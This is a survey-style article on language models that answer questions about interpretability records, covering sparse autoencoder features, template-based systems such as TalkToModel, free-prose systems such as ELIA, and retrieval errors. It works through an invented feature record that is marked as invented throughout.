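# Language Models as Conversational Front Ends to Interpretability Results

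## What the language model is asked about and where errors enter

A conversational front end to interpretability results is a language model that answers questions about the inner workings of another AI model, using data that researchers have already collected. The data comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between input and output. For one modern language model, it can include measurements of hundreds of thousands of parts, which few people outside the field can read. A user who wants to know which parts respond to dates would rather type the question and get a sentence back.

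The subject model is the one under study, and the front-end model answers the user's question. Unless the front-end model is equipped to run its own experiments, it can base its answer only on the stored data.

### What interpretability data looks like

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A component is any part of the model that researchers can analyse separately.

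The neuron is the smallest component in common use. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define it as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that transforms each token's numbers separately. A neuron fires when its value is positive. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Some have recognisable specialities, such as attending to the neighbouring token or following grammatical links.

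Neurons are awkward to describe because a single one often fires for several unrelated kinds of content. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and they manage it by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons. To pull the combinations apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the subject model's internal activity. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the two steps as

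z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of numbers at one place in the subject model, and z is a much longer list with no negative entries. The function f turns negative values into zeros, or keeps only the largest entries. Training adjusts the W and b terms to bring the reconstruction h′ closer to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, corresponding to a direction in the subject model's activity that tends to respond to one kind of content. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. In such autoencoders, fewer than 1% of the features are typically active on a given input.

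A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. In a much-studied example, the subject model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice, another suppresses the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The direct way to test whether a component matters to an output is to set its activity to zero, run the subject model again on the same text, and measure the change. This takes one extra run per component, which adds up to a lot of computation when thousands are active. Hanna and colleagues note that estimates from gradients (the slopes that show how the output reacts to tiny changes) are faster but of lower quality. Both methods produce an attribution score, a number for how much an input or a component contributed to an output.

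SHAP, the best-known kind of attribution score, predates this use and mostly serves prediction models that work on tables, such as those that score loan applications. It averages the effect of one input variable, such as the length of the loan, over all possible combinations of the variables. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had language models turn SHAP scores into explanations for people a prediction model had rejected. Much of the careful measurement of language models as explainers comes from that setting, and the findings may not apply unchanged to neurons and circuits.

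### Public stores and how a label gets written

Producing this data takes a lot of computing, so researchers publish it for others to reuse. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) introduced an early collection of this data for neurons. The collection covered 25 models, most of them small, and combined the output of three existing methods. It included the 20 text passages that activated each neuron most strongly for every model, but descriptions written by GPT-4 for only two.

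Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, holds far more. It advertises over five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, with a search over 50 million features and similar directions. It also hosts circuit graphs and a browser for attention heads. Programs can query it too, which a front end needs.

A record is the stored data about one component or one run of an analysis. According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, a feature's record includes statistics, the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. Many records also have a label, a short description in ordinary words.

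A language model usually writes the label, because nobody could read through millions of features by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the process in three steps:

- They run the subject model over 10 million tokens of text and save each feature's activity.
- For each feature they give a language model 40 short passages on which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for an interpretation.
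- They give the interpretation to a language model along with other passages, and score how well it separates passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

Scoring methods differ, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. In simulation scoring, the older standard, a language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activity token by token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 in the original simulation study. In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested standard labels for 27 features on separating active from inactive passages. The labels averaged 85%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

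### An invented record

The following record is invented. It describes one feature of an imaginary subject model and will serve as the running example.

| Field | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Component | Layer 12, feature 4071 |
| Label | "days of the week" |
| Label score | 0.81 |
| Active on | 0.8% of tokens |
| Top tokens | "Monday", "Tuesday", "deadline" |
| Removal test, one prompt | Probability of "morning" falls from 0.42 to 0.37 |

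Real records look similar. The Neuronpedia record for feature 4445 in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from OpenAI, has the label "specific days of the week followed by a time indicator". The output tokens the feature promotes most are "morning" and "afternoon". It is active on 0.092% of the tokens in a sample of 24,576 text snippets, each 128 tokens long.

The invented feature activates almost nine times as often as that one, and day names are not common enough in ordinary text to explain that rate. The rate and the presence of "deadline" among the top tokens suggest that feature 4071 responds to something broader than its label.

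### The chain from subject model to answer

The chain from the subject model to the answer the user reads runs through an analysis, a record, a label and retrieved text. An error can enter at any link, and later links cannot detect it.

Errors can enter during analysis if the autoencoder divides the subject model's activity in the wrong places. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an expert compared two features. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The other fired only on "state". Each label was accurate for its own feature, but the split between the features was arbitrary. Feature 4071 could likewise cover Monday and Tuesday while another feature covers the remaining days, and no one could tell from its record. All three experts in the study attributed most failures to the autoencoder rather than the label writer, but each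 judged only about a hundred features by hand and used a classifier to extend those judgments to the other 16,000 or so.

Attribution scores can introduce errors at the same link. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 autoencoder features with the effects of intervening on those features. The two correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 on a feature's importance, and showed no reliable correlation on the direction of its effect. A record that stored such a score instead of the result of a removal test might therefore have the wrong sign for "morning".

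The stored record depends on which texts someone chooses to run and which results they keep. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder were active fewer than 200 times in their 10-million-token sample, but the share was 15% with text closer to the training data. A feature that looks nearly dead in one record may therefore be fairly active in another. The stored examples also tend to be the strongest activations. According to Parkhamchuk and Payne, these often look clean, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The removal test for feature 4071 is similarly limited because it covers a single prompt, and the drop could vanish on another.

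The label "days of the week" leaves out "deadline", one of the feature's three top tokens. It also describes only what the feature responds to, not how it affects the output. Neuronpedia has a record for a feature of Google's Gemma-2-27B with exactly this label, and the output tokens that the feature suppresses most are "Thursday", "Wednesday" and "Tuesday". A reader could wrongly conclude from the label that the feature makes the model produce day names. Some features are best described by their output. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a feature that an older method labelled "citation numbers". In every sampled text, the token after the feature's peak was "8". A newer method, which also gives the label writer those following tokens, produced the label "say 8". Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 labels inadequate by at least one of their criteria.

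A good label score only partly protects against error. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, obtained similar scores from trained models and from models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The score of 0.81 for feature 4071 is some evidence that the label predicts when the feature fires, but not that the subject model uses the feature for anything.

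Retrieval finds the relevant records and places them in the front-end model's prompt. One of Neuronpedia's search methods compares the query with the wording of the labels, so it can miss a badly labeled record. If a front end searched this way, a user who asked which features respond to deadlines would probably never get feature 4071, and a user who asked about days of the week might get the wrong one of several features with nearly the same label. Retrieval can also cut a record short. If it left out the words "one prompt" from the removal test, a single observation would read like a general rule.

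**Answer.** Even with the full and correct record in its prompt, the front-end model can misreport it. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term plausible falsehood for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the stored data. "Feature 4071 responds only to the names of days" would be one: it fits the label, and the "deadline" entry contradicts it. They also split accuracy into three parts, which they defined for input variables in tables but which suit the invented record well enough:

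- Value accuracy is the share of stated values that are correct. An answer that gave the new probability of "morning" as 0.32 would lose here.
- Sign accuracy is the share of stated directions that are correct. Writing that removal makes "morning" more likely would be a sign error.
- Rank accuracy is the share of items placed in the right order of importance. For a record that ranked several features by their effect on "morning", it would check whether the answer kept the order.

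Some misreadings get past all three. The fall from 0.42 to 0.37 is 5 percentage points, or about 12% of the original probability. An answer that called feature 4071 "the reason the model predicts 'morning'" could quote both numbers correctly and still mislead, because most of the probability remains without the feature.

### Faithful to the record, faithful to the subject model

The word "faithful" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them causes trouble. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the SHAP output as the ground truth and call an explanation faithful when it matches. Feldhus and Kopf want a description to be faithful to the model's internal processing, which is a much harder standard. It is useful to keep separate names for the two:

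- An answer is **faithful to the record** if it gives what the record contains and adds nothing.
- An answer, or a record, is **faithful to the subject model** if it describes what the subject model really does.

A **hallucination** is a statement in an answer that the record contradicts or does not support. **Grounding** means linking each statement in an answer to a particular record that a reader can look up. Grounding makes hallucinations easier to find, but it cannot correct errors in the record itself.

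Suppose further tests on the imaginary subject model show that feature 4071 responds to scheduled times in general, including "appointment" and "due". The answer "Feature 4071 has the label 'days of the week', so it picks out days of the week" repeats the label but is false about the subject model. If the front-end model instead guesses from the word "deadline" that the feature is about schedules, the answer is correct but still a hallucination, because no stored result supports it. A program that checked answers against the label would accept the false answer and reject the true one.

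### Three views and what divides them

The chain leaves a designer with a choice about its last link: how much should the front-end model be free to say?

On the most cautious view, the language model should only work out what the user is asking. A program then picks a fixed answer or fills in a template that has gaps for values from the record. No template for feature 4071 would contain the word "only" unless a person had put it there. However, users can then get answers only to questions that somebody anticipated.

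On a second view, the front-end model can write its own answer from retrieved records. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes roughly this kind of system, in which one model summarizes charts and data about another. Such a system can explain a removal test to a beginner or compare two features in ways no template covers.

The third view is that the records themselves may be unreliable, so the front-end model should gather new evidence. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the subject model. For feature 4071, such an agent could run the removal test on fifty more prompts before answering.

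Which view is right turns on four questions, all of them at least partly open to measurement:

- Which errors remain when the right record is already in the prompt? If there are few, templates give up flexibility for little gain.
- Is the stored data right? Where it is wrong, a template passes the mistake on as surely as a free-written answer does, and the case for new measurements grows.
- Do automatic checks catch the errors that front-end models make? Free-written answers depend on this most, because nobody has reviewed their wording in advance.
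- Do readers come away understanding the subject model better, or only trusting the answer more?

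## The case for fixed answers, with the model only interpreting the question

In the strictest design, the front-end model only turns the user's question into a formal query. A program runs the query on the stored records and puts the result into a template, so the model cannot misquote a value, reverse the direction of an effect or put components in the wrong order.

The main argument for this design is that it confines the model's errors to a short query, whereas a free-written answer can go wrong in any sentence, in ways nobody foresaw. Researchers can score the query automatically against a correct one, and a user can read it to see how the system interpreted the question. The wording of the answers comes from a few dozen templates, all of which a person can review before anyone uses the system.

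### How TalkToModel works

The best-known system of this kind is TalkToModel. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a system for models that make predictions from tables of data. One example model predicts diabetes from a patient's age, glucose level, body mass index (BMI) and other variables. Setting up the system and answering a question takes four steps.

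1. **Build the grammar.** The grammar is a set of rules for valid queries. It lists the operations, such as filtering the data, changing a value or ranking input variables by importance, and the arguments each one accepts. For a new dataset, a program adds the names of its columns. A filter on age accepts only numbers that occur in the user's question. If someone asks for the three most important input variables for people over thirty-five, the correct query is "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Slack and colleagues kept the queries close to English because language models translate into them more accurately.
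2. **Generate training pairs.** The system comes with 687 templates that pair a question with its query and leave gaps for column names and values. A program fills the gaps from the new dataset, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. Nobody has to label them by hand.
3. **Fine-tune the parser.** The parser is the language model that translates questions into queries. Slack and colleagues trained T5, a fairly small model from Google, on the generated pairs. When the parser writes a query, a technique called guided decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. The program can therefore run whatever comes out.
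4. **Compose the response.** The program runs the query and puts the results into the template for each operation. If a query contains several operations, it joins their templates. The response also repeats the filter, for example "age greater than 30", so that the user can see which people it covers.

For follow-up questions, the grammar has operations that look up the last filter or the last operation in the conversation. This lets "them" in "What do you predict for them?" refer to the group from the previous question.

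Slack and colleagues checked the grammar against 31 typical questions from a list based on interviews with designers of AI products, and found it could express 30 of them. They wrote the queries themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often the parser translates a question correctly. Some of the queries also match their questions only loosely. For a question about the system's overall logic, the query returns a ranking of input variables and a list of interactions between them, which is only part of what a person might mean.

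The parser did less well. Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paid online workers to reword them, and counted how often the parser produced exactly the right query. The best version was right 76.8% of the time on diabetes, 66.4% on reoffending and 63.5% on loans. On queries whose structure was absent from the training pairs, it was right only 24% to 51% of the time.

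### InterroLang and LLMCheckup

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to language models that classify text, such as one that flags offensive tweets. It added operations for finding the words that contributed most to a prediction, changing a text so that the prediction flips, and retrieving similar training examples. These operations still concern inputs and predictions, and none of them looks up a neuron or an attention head.

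InterroLang's parser uses adapters, which are small trainable modules inside an otherwise unchanged model. One adapter identifies the operation and another picks out details such as an ID number. The parser correctly interpreted 79% to 84% of the questions that participants typed in a user study. GPT-Neo, which is about 25 times as large and worked from examples in its prompt, correctly interpreted 67% to 73%.

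InterroLang also asks the user to clarify when several operations seem likely or a necessary detail is missing. It interprets the word "it" as the last text mentioned in the conversation. The one exception to the strict design is an operation in which a language model writes a free-text reason for a prediction.

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses the same language model as both the subject model and the front end, and compares two ways of parsing questions without fine-tuning. In guided decoding, the prompt contains 20 example questions chosen for their similarity to the user's, but these may not cover the operation the user needs. In the paper's alternative, multi-prompt parsing, the model first picks an operation from a simplified list of all of them, then is given a few examples of that operation and fills in the details. All five models tested did better with multi-prompt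 parsing, and the best rose from 67% to 88%.

Multi-prompt parsing does not force the model to follow the grammar, so LLMCheckup needs extra checks. If the model names an unknown operation, a program substitutes the most similar valid one. If the query contains an ID that is not in the question, the program deletes the ID.

Such checks mattered more than the prompting method. *CoXQL* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 31 operations, found that multi-prompt parsing mostly did no better than guided decoding, and often did worse. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 68% with multi-prompt parsing and 83% with guided decoding. Multi-prompt parsing reached 94% once a program also checked the query's form and numbers. Requests with several details remained difficult. Every model failed on "Top 3 important features for id 3!", where "features" means words in the input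 text. With guided decoding, the models usually got the number three right but tended to name an explanation method the user had not asked for.

### Tool calls in place of a grammar

Newer systems use tool calls instead of a special grammar. The developer gives the front-end model a list of functions, with a description of each and the arguments it takes, and the model replies with a function's name and arguments in a fixed format. Current language models can do this without any training on the particular dataset.

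*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) uses tool calls to answer questions about a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. Four language models chose among 20 functions and got the calls exactly right in 74% to 94% of cases. The paper compares the 94% with TalkToModel's 76.8%, but the two systems were tested on different questions, and 76.8% was TalkToModel's best result on three datasets. The interface also lists the planned calls and shows a sentence from the language model about what it is going to do.

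Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) describe the strictest recent version of this approach in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. Their system explains predictions of heart disease and never sends the results of a call back to the language model. This rule was meant to keep patient data away from outside companies, but it also prevents the model from altering a result. They tested six models on 343 turns of conversation. Many turns were deliberately awkward, such as ones that left out the patient's number, contradicted an earlier turn, or asked for things the system could not do.

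| System | Source | Method | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Slack and colleagues | Fine-tuned T5 Large, guided decoding | Reworded questions, three datasets | 64–77% |
| InterroLang | Feldhus and colleagues | Adapters | Users' own questions, three datasets | 79–84% |
| LLMCheckup | Wang and colleagues | Multi-prompt parsing, five models | 119 questions | 64–88% |
| CoXQL | Wang and colleagues | Multi-prompt parsing with checks, seven models | 112 questions | 78–94% |
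| Explainability Assistant, energy | Krjutškov and colleagues | Tool calls, four models | Two sets of 100 questions | 74–94% |
| Explainability Assistant, heart disease | Barbu and colleagues | Tool calls, six models | 343 turns | 72–90% |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend, and the last one is probably the hardest. But the kind of error has changed. In the heart disease test, 97% to 100% of the models' calls were well formed, and the models invented functions in at most 2% of cases. The dense version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote a valid call every time and was still wrong on about one turn in ten. A valid query for the wrong thing returns a normal-looking answer instead of the error message that a malformed query would produce.

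Most of the six models are small or low-cost, and well behind the best available in late 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they may not avoid them all, because some questions are ambiguous to any reader.

### The invented record as an example

None of these systems answers questions about neurons or features, but their design is easy to adapt for that purpose. The table below follows one question about the invented feature 4071 from start to finish.

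| Step | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | What happens to "morning" if I remove feature 4071 in layer 12? |
| Query | removal_test(layer=12, feature=4071, token="morning") |
| Template | Prompts tested: {n}. Removing feature {feature} in layer {layer} changed the probability of "{token}" from {before} to {after}. |
| Answer | Prompts tested: 1. Removing feature 4071 in layer 12 changed the probability of "morning" from 0.42 to 0.37. |

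The front-end model writes only the second row. The answer has to mention that the test covered a single prompt, because the template has a slot for that detail. A wrong value in the record would still appear in the answer.

### What can still go wrong

If the model fills in a detail that the user left out, the answer may be about the wrong component. Suppose the user asks about "feature 4071" without naming a layer. Stores often have a separate autoencoder for each layer, so many layers may have a feature 4071. If the model assumes layer 0, the user gets a correct answer about a feature they didn't ask about. Barbu and colleagues found that when the user gave no patient number, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes used patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. Across the six models, accuracy on requests with a missing detail ranged from 50% to 91%. A program could catch many of these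 cases by rejecting any layer or feature number that does not occur in the conversation.

**The system can misread a follow-up question.** Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, give an example from TalkToModel. A user asks what the model would predict if a patient's glucose was 50, and then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50 and set the patient's BMI to 105, which changed the prediction to diabetes. The same thing could happen if a user compared feature 4071 with a feature for months and then asked what happens "if I remove it". InterroLang's rule of taking the last item mentioned would pick the feature for months, whichever one the user meant.

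There seems to be a trade-off between carrying details over from earlier turns and handling requests that conflict with them. A model that readily guesses what "it" means is helpful in an ordinary follow-up but misleading when the request is ambiguous. In the heart disease test, the dense version of Gemma 4 got 95% of turns right when it had to carry a detail over, but only 20% when the request conflicted with the earlier conversation. The mixture-of-experts version, which uses only part of its network for each token, scored 71% and 87% respectively.

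A good template repeats the model's interpretation of the question so that the user can notice a mistake. TalkToModel's answer in the glucose example stated that glucose was 50 and BMI was 105, so an attentive user could have seen the error. The template for feature 4071 repeats the layer, the feature and the token for the same reason. This only helps users who read the whole sentence and remember exactly what they asked.

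**The question is outside the grammar.** A user might ask whether the subject model uses feature 4071 to plan around deadlines. The record contains no test of that, and the system should say so. Guided decoding can prevent this because it forces the parser to write a valid query even when none fits, so the grammar needs an operation that means "cannot answer". LLMCheckup substitutes the most similar operation, which carries the same risk, since a user who asks about planning could get the label "days of the week" in reply.

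Models that make tool calls can also mishandle unsupported requests. The six models in the heart disease test were right on these requests 64% to 92% of the time. Some answered questions about treatment or prognosis by running several explanations of the patient's prediction. When a model correctly makes no call, there is no result to put in a template, and in this system the user sees only what the model writes. Fixed wording for refusals would cover these cases.

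A bare refusal may not be enough either. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. When an explanation didn't cover a question, participants often inferred an answer from it anyway. In a larger online experiment, Xuan and colleagues found that people recognised unsupported conclusions more often when a chatbot explained such limits and offered a more suitable explanation. It would help if a refusal also said what the record contains, for example "This record has one removal test and no tests of planning."

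A template can overstate a result if the person who wrote it worded it carelessly. In one TalkToModel example, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 among eight input variables, and the response calls it "highly important" for the predictions. The rank shows that BMI matters more than most of the other variables, but not how much any of them matters.

Records about components offer plenty of similar traps:

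- "Feature 4071 detects days of the week" turns a label into a finding. "Feature 4071 has the label 'days of the week', with a score of 0.81" keeps to the record.
- "Feature 4071 causes the model to predict 'morning'" turns one removal test into a general rule. The test supports a causal claim about a single prompt, and a small effect even there.
- "Feature 4071 is active on days of the week in 0.8% of tokens" joins two fields that the record keeps apart. The 0.8% covers everything the feature responds to, including "deadline".

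A badly chosen verb in a template affects every answer that uses the template, possibly across millions of records, but one edit corrects them all. If a front-end model writes each answer from scratch, somebody has to find its overstatements one at a time.

### Is fixed text too rigid?

The usual objection is that such systems are stiff and hard to extend. Feldhus and colleagues accept that templates prevent hallucinations but say they make the dialogue less natural. Nguyen and colleagues add that every new operation or dataset tends to need more rules, templates or training examples. Their system, SimXAI, replaces these with one language model that chooses a function and then writes the answer. In their user study, people answered more questions correctly with SimXAI than with the original TalkToModel.

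That result is weaker evidence against templates than it looks, because SimXAI replaced both the parser and the templates, so the study cannot separate their effects. In every failure that Nguyen and colleagues print, the system failed to understand the question. TalkToModel misread "it", InterroLang replied that a request was outside its expertise, and an older system called XAgent did not understand "Why?" A designer could fix these problems with tool calls and keep the templates.

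Letting the model word its own answers also introduces errors. Human judges found that 93.6% of SimXAI's answers in one test and 91.5% in another were faithful to what the function had returned. SimXAI runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But a system that writes its own answers still has to interpret the question first, so its writing errors add to its interpretation errors. SimXAI chose the wrong function in 4% to 14% of cases.

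The objection is stronger for lay readers. The answer about feature 4071 is accurate, but a beginner may not know what removing a feature means or whether a fall from 0.42 to 0.37 is large. Templates can include a standard definition but cannot adjust it to what the person has already understood.

### Free prose with values from a program

A compromise is to let the model write the sentences while a program supplies the values. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call their version SymGen. The model receives the data and writes a text with placeholders, each naming a field. A program then replaces every placeholder with the value of that field. For feature 4071, the model might write:

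"Without this feature, the probability of 'morning' goes from {{before}} to {{after}}."

The model never generates the numbers 0.42 or 0.37. A reader can point at either number and see which field it came from.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99.5% of the placeholders named the right field. When they instead added the links afterwards, by searching the finished text for values that occur in the data, they found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many fields contain the same number. In a study with 60 people, the links cut the time needed to check a summary by about 20% but did not help people find more errors.

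With this method, up to 4% of the texts in the tests of text quality contained a placeholder that the program could not fill. On questions about company finances, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 fell from 94% to 66% when it had to use placeholders with no examples in the prompt. GPT-4's share fell much less, and it did not fall at all when the prompt included a few examples.

Placeholders protect the values but not the words around them, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. Consider this sentence:

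"Removing feature 4071 makes 'morning' much less likely, from {{before}} to {{after}}, because the model uses it to recognise days."

Both numbers will be right, but "much" is an exaggeration, and nothing in the record supports the part after "because". In Van den Bulck and colleagues' terms, placeholders nearly guarantee value accuracy but leave sign and rank accuracy to the model. A designer can protect those too by having the program choose between "more likely" and "less likely" and put lists in order. This would not be difficult, since SymGen's placeholders can already contain calculations. It would not prevent unsupported reasons, however, because the record has no field for a reason.

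## The case for letting the model write answers from stored records

A template can print everything in a record, but readers may still not understand it. Records often hold twenty or more example texts, and a circuit analysis produces a graph of features spread over many layers. Aaron Eidt and Nils Feldhus built the ELIA system to address this problem. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, they argue that such output is inaccessible to developers, experts in other fields and policymakers, who may have the most to gain from it.

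Readers also need more kinds of answers than a set of templates can cover. A beginner needs the removal test for feature 4071 explained, while an engineer may want it compared with the same test on other features, and somebody would have to write a template for each.

The best argument for free prose is that much of a record is text, which a template can copy but not interpret. A front-end model could write, "The label is 'days of the week', but one of the three top tokens is 'deadline', so the label may be too narrow." A template would print the label and the tokens on separate lines and leave the reader to notice the mismatch. However, the model's remark that the label may be too narrow is already an inference, and a system that allows it has to stop the model from going on to claim that the feature detects schedules.

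It is hard to guarantee that a model's answers will stay faithful to the stored records. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) note that models given the right passages still contradict them or go beyond them.

### How ELIA turns an analysis into prose

ELIA is a web application whose subject model is OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its front-end model is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that accepts images as well as text. The user types a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and can then run three analyses of how OLMo-2 processes it.

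Attribution analysis measures how much each input token contributed to each output token. In ELIA, the user chooses one of three methods. Saliency uses the gradient at each input token. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Occlusion hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. All three produce a grid of attribution scores, which ELIA draws as a heatmap.

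Function vector analysis compares the prompt with known types of task. Eidt and Feldhus assembled 120 categories, such as naming capitals or detecting spam, with five example prompts each. They ran the examples through OLMo-2, took the list of numbers at the last token of the last layer, and averaged these lists within each category to get its function vector. ELIA computes the same kind of list for the user's prompt and compares it with every function vector by cosine similarity:

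cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The prompt about France scores highly on "Country Capitals" and "Next Item". These scores show that OLMo-2 represents the prompt much like other prompts of those types, but they don't show which components produce the answer.

Circuit tracing looks for those components using a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 512 features per layer. The front-end model labels each feature from the tokens that activate it most. ELIA then draws the active features as a graph, layer by layer, with thicker lines for stronger influence.

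To explain a heatmap or a circuit graph, ELIA prompts the front-end model with the picture the user sees and a short text that a program writes by fixed rules. For a heatmap, the text lists the most influential input tokens and the most affected output tokens, and for a circuit graph it summarises the main feature activity. The text gives the model values that it might misread from shades of colour. The rules also influence what the explanation covers, because anything they leave out reaches the model only through the picture.

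ELIA runs the front-end model at a low temperature, so that it nearly always picks the most probable token, and with a fixed seed, so that any random choices come out the same way. A user who repeats an analysis should therefore get almost the same explanation, though it can still be wrong.

A model's answers may not stay consistent over time, even at temperature zero. With that setting, Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, got the same verdicts on one test case in nine of ten runs. Six days later, three new runs all gave the opposite answer. A system that needs stable wording should save each explanation with the analysis it describes. After generating an explanation, ELIA checks its statements against the data, partly with the same model that wrote them.

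### What follow-up questions would add

ELIA narrates analyses but does not support open dialogue. The user can click on a feature to get an explanation, but cannot ask what a sentence in it means. During ELIA's user study, participants often asked the person running the session for context, which suggests that the fixed narrative left them with questions.

Users could get answers to many of their follow-up questions in a dialogue. If an explanation describes an attribution score of 0.32 as high, the user could ask what scores are normal for this method. If a feature has the label "country capitals", the user could ask whether it is also active for "The capital of Japan is". The main reason to prefer a conversation to a well-written caption is that users can test the explanation by asking questions like these.

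Follow-up questions make the system's job harder. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of 666 human-written conversations averaging eight turns, focuses on questions that depend on earlier turns, leave out necessary details or have no answer in the documents. For example, "Does it also fire on months?" is useless as a search query because it names neither a layer nor a feature. The front-end model first has to rewrite it as "Does feature 4071 in layer 12 respond to the names of months?"

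ELIA avoids this problem because each explanation describes an analysis that the user has just run or selected. In an open conversation, the next question may be about any record in the store, so the system has to find the right one.

### Finding the right record

The two basic ways to find a record are exact lookup and similarity search. In exact lookup, a program takes the subject model, its version, the layer and the feature number, and returns the one record with that combination, or nothing if there is no match. Similarity search looks for records whose labels are close in meaning to the question. An embedding model turns each label and the question into lists of numbers, and the search returns the records whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the question's.

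In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a similarity search over the feature labels of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers and an autoencoder of 16,384 features for each layer. A user interested in plants has no feature number to look up and could not browse more than 400,000 labels. In one example, the user typed "plant", accepted a more detailed wording that the system suggested, and found a feature in layer 4 labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics", though one of the texts that activated it strongly was about a factory.

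Similarity search, by contrast, is weak when the user does have a number. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that embeddings preserve the general meaning of a text but blur details such as serial numbers and rare names. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested whether systems could find one printed figure, from a named row and column, among thousands of similar ones. A system that read the documents in a structured way answered 70.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 12.5% for similarity search.

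A sensible design therefore uses both exact lookup and similarity search. In tests on code search, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) found that embeddings outperformed word matching only when the query contained no rare identifier, and that combining the two methods beat either alone. For interpretability records, however, the program should use only exact lookup if the question contains a layer and a feature number. If the question describes a concept, similarity search can find candidates, and exact lookup can then fetch the full record of the one the user picks.

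The table below adds some neighbours to the running example. Any of them could end up in the prompt by mistake.

| Record (invented) | Label |
|---|---|
| Model version 2, layer 12, feature 4071 | "days of the week" |
| Model version 2, layer 21, feature 4071 | "legal citations" |
| Model version 1, layer 12, feature 4071 | "closing quotation marks" |
| Model version 2, layer 9, feature 880 | "names of weekdays" |

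Suppose a user asks what feature 4071 in layer 12 does. An embedding model represents "layer 12" and "layer 21" similarly, so the search may return the record for feature 4071 in layer 21. The front-end model then reports that feature 4071 responds to legal citations, which matches the record it received but is wrong for the feature the user asked about.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well 13 embedding models handle numbers. They gave each model a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, they did no better than guessing. The test required comparing sizes, which is harder than recognising the same number twice, so it probably overstates the risk of confusing feature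 numbers. Exact lookup removes that risk completely and takes almost no effort.

An answer can draw on records from the wrong version of a model. Developers retrain models, and researchers then train new autoencoders on them. Each autoencoder numbers its features independently, so feature 4071 in version 1 may have nothing in common with feature 4071 in version 2. Software manuals pose a similar problem. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard retrieval system about a setting in version 2.0 of a programming library. The system ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven, because that version lacked the setting and the later manuals all described it.

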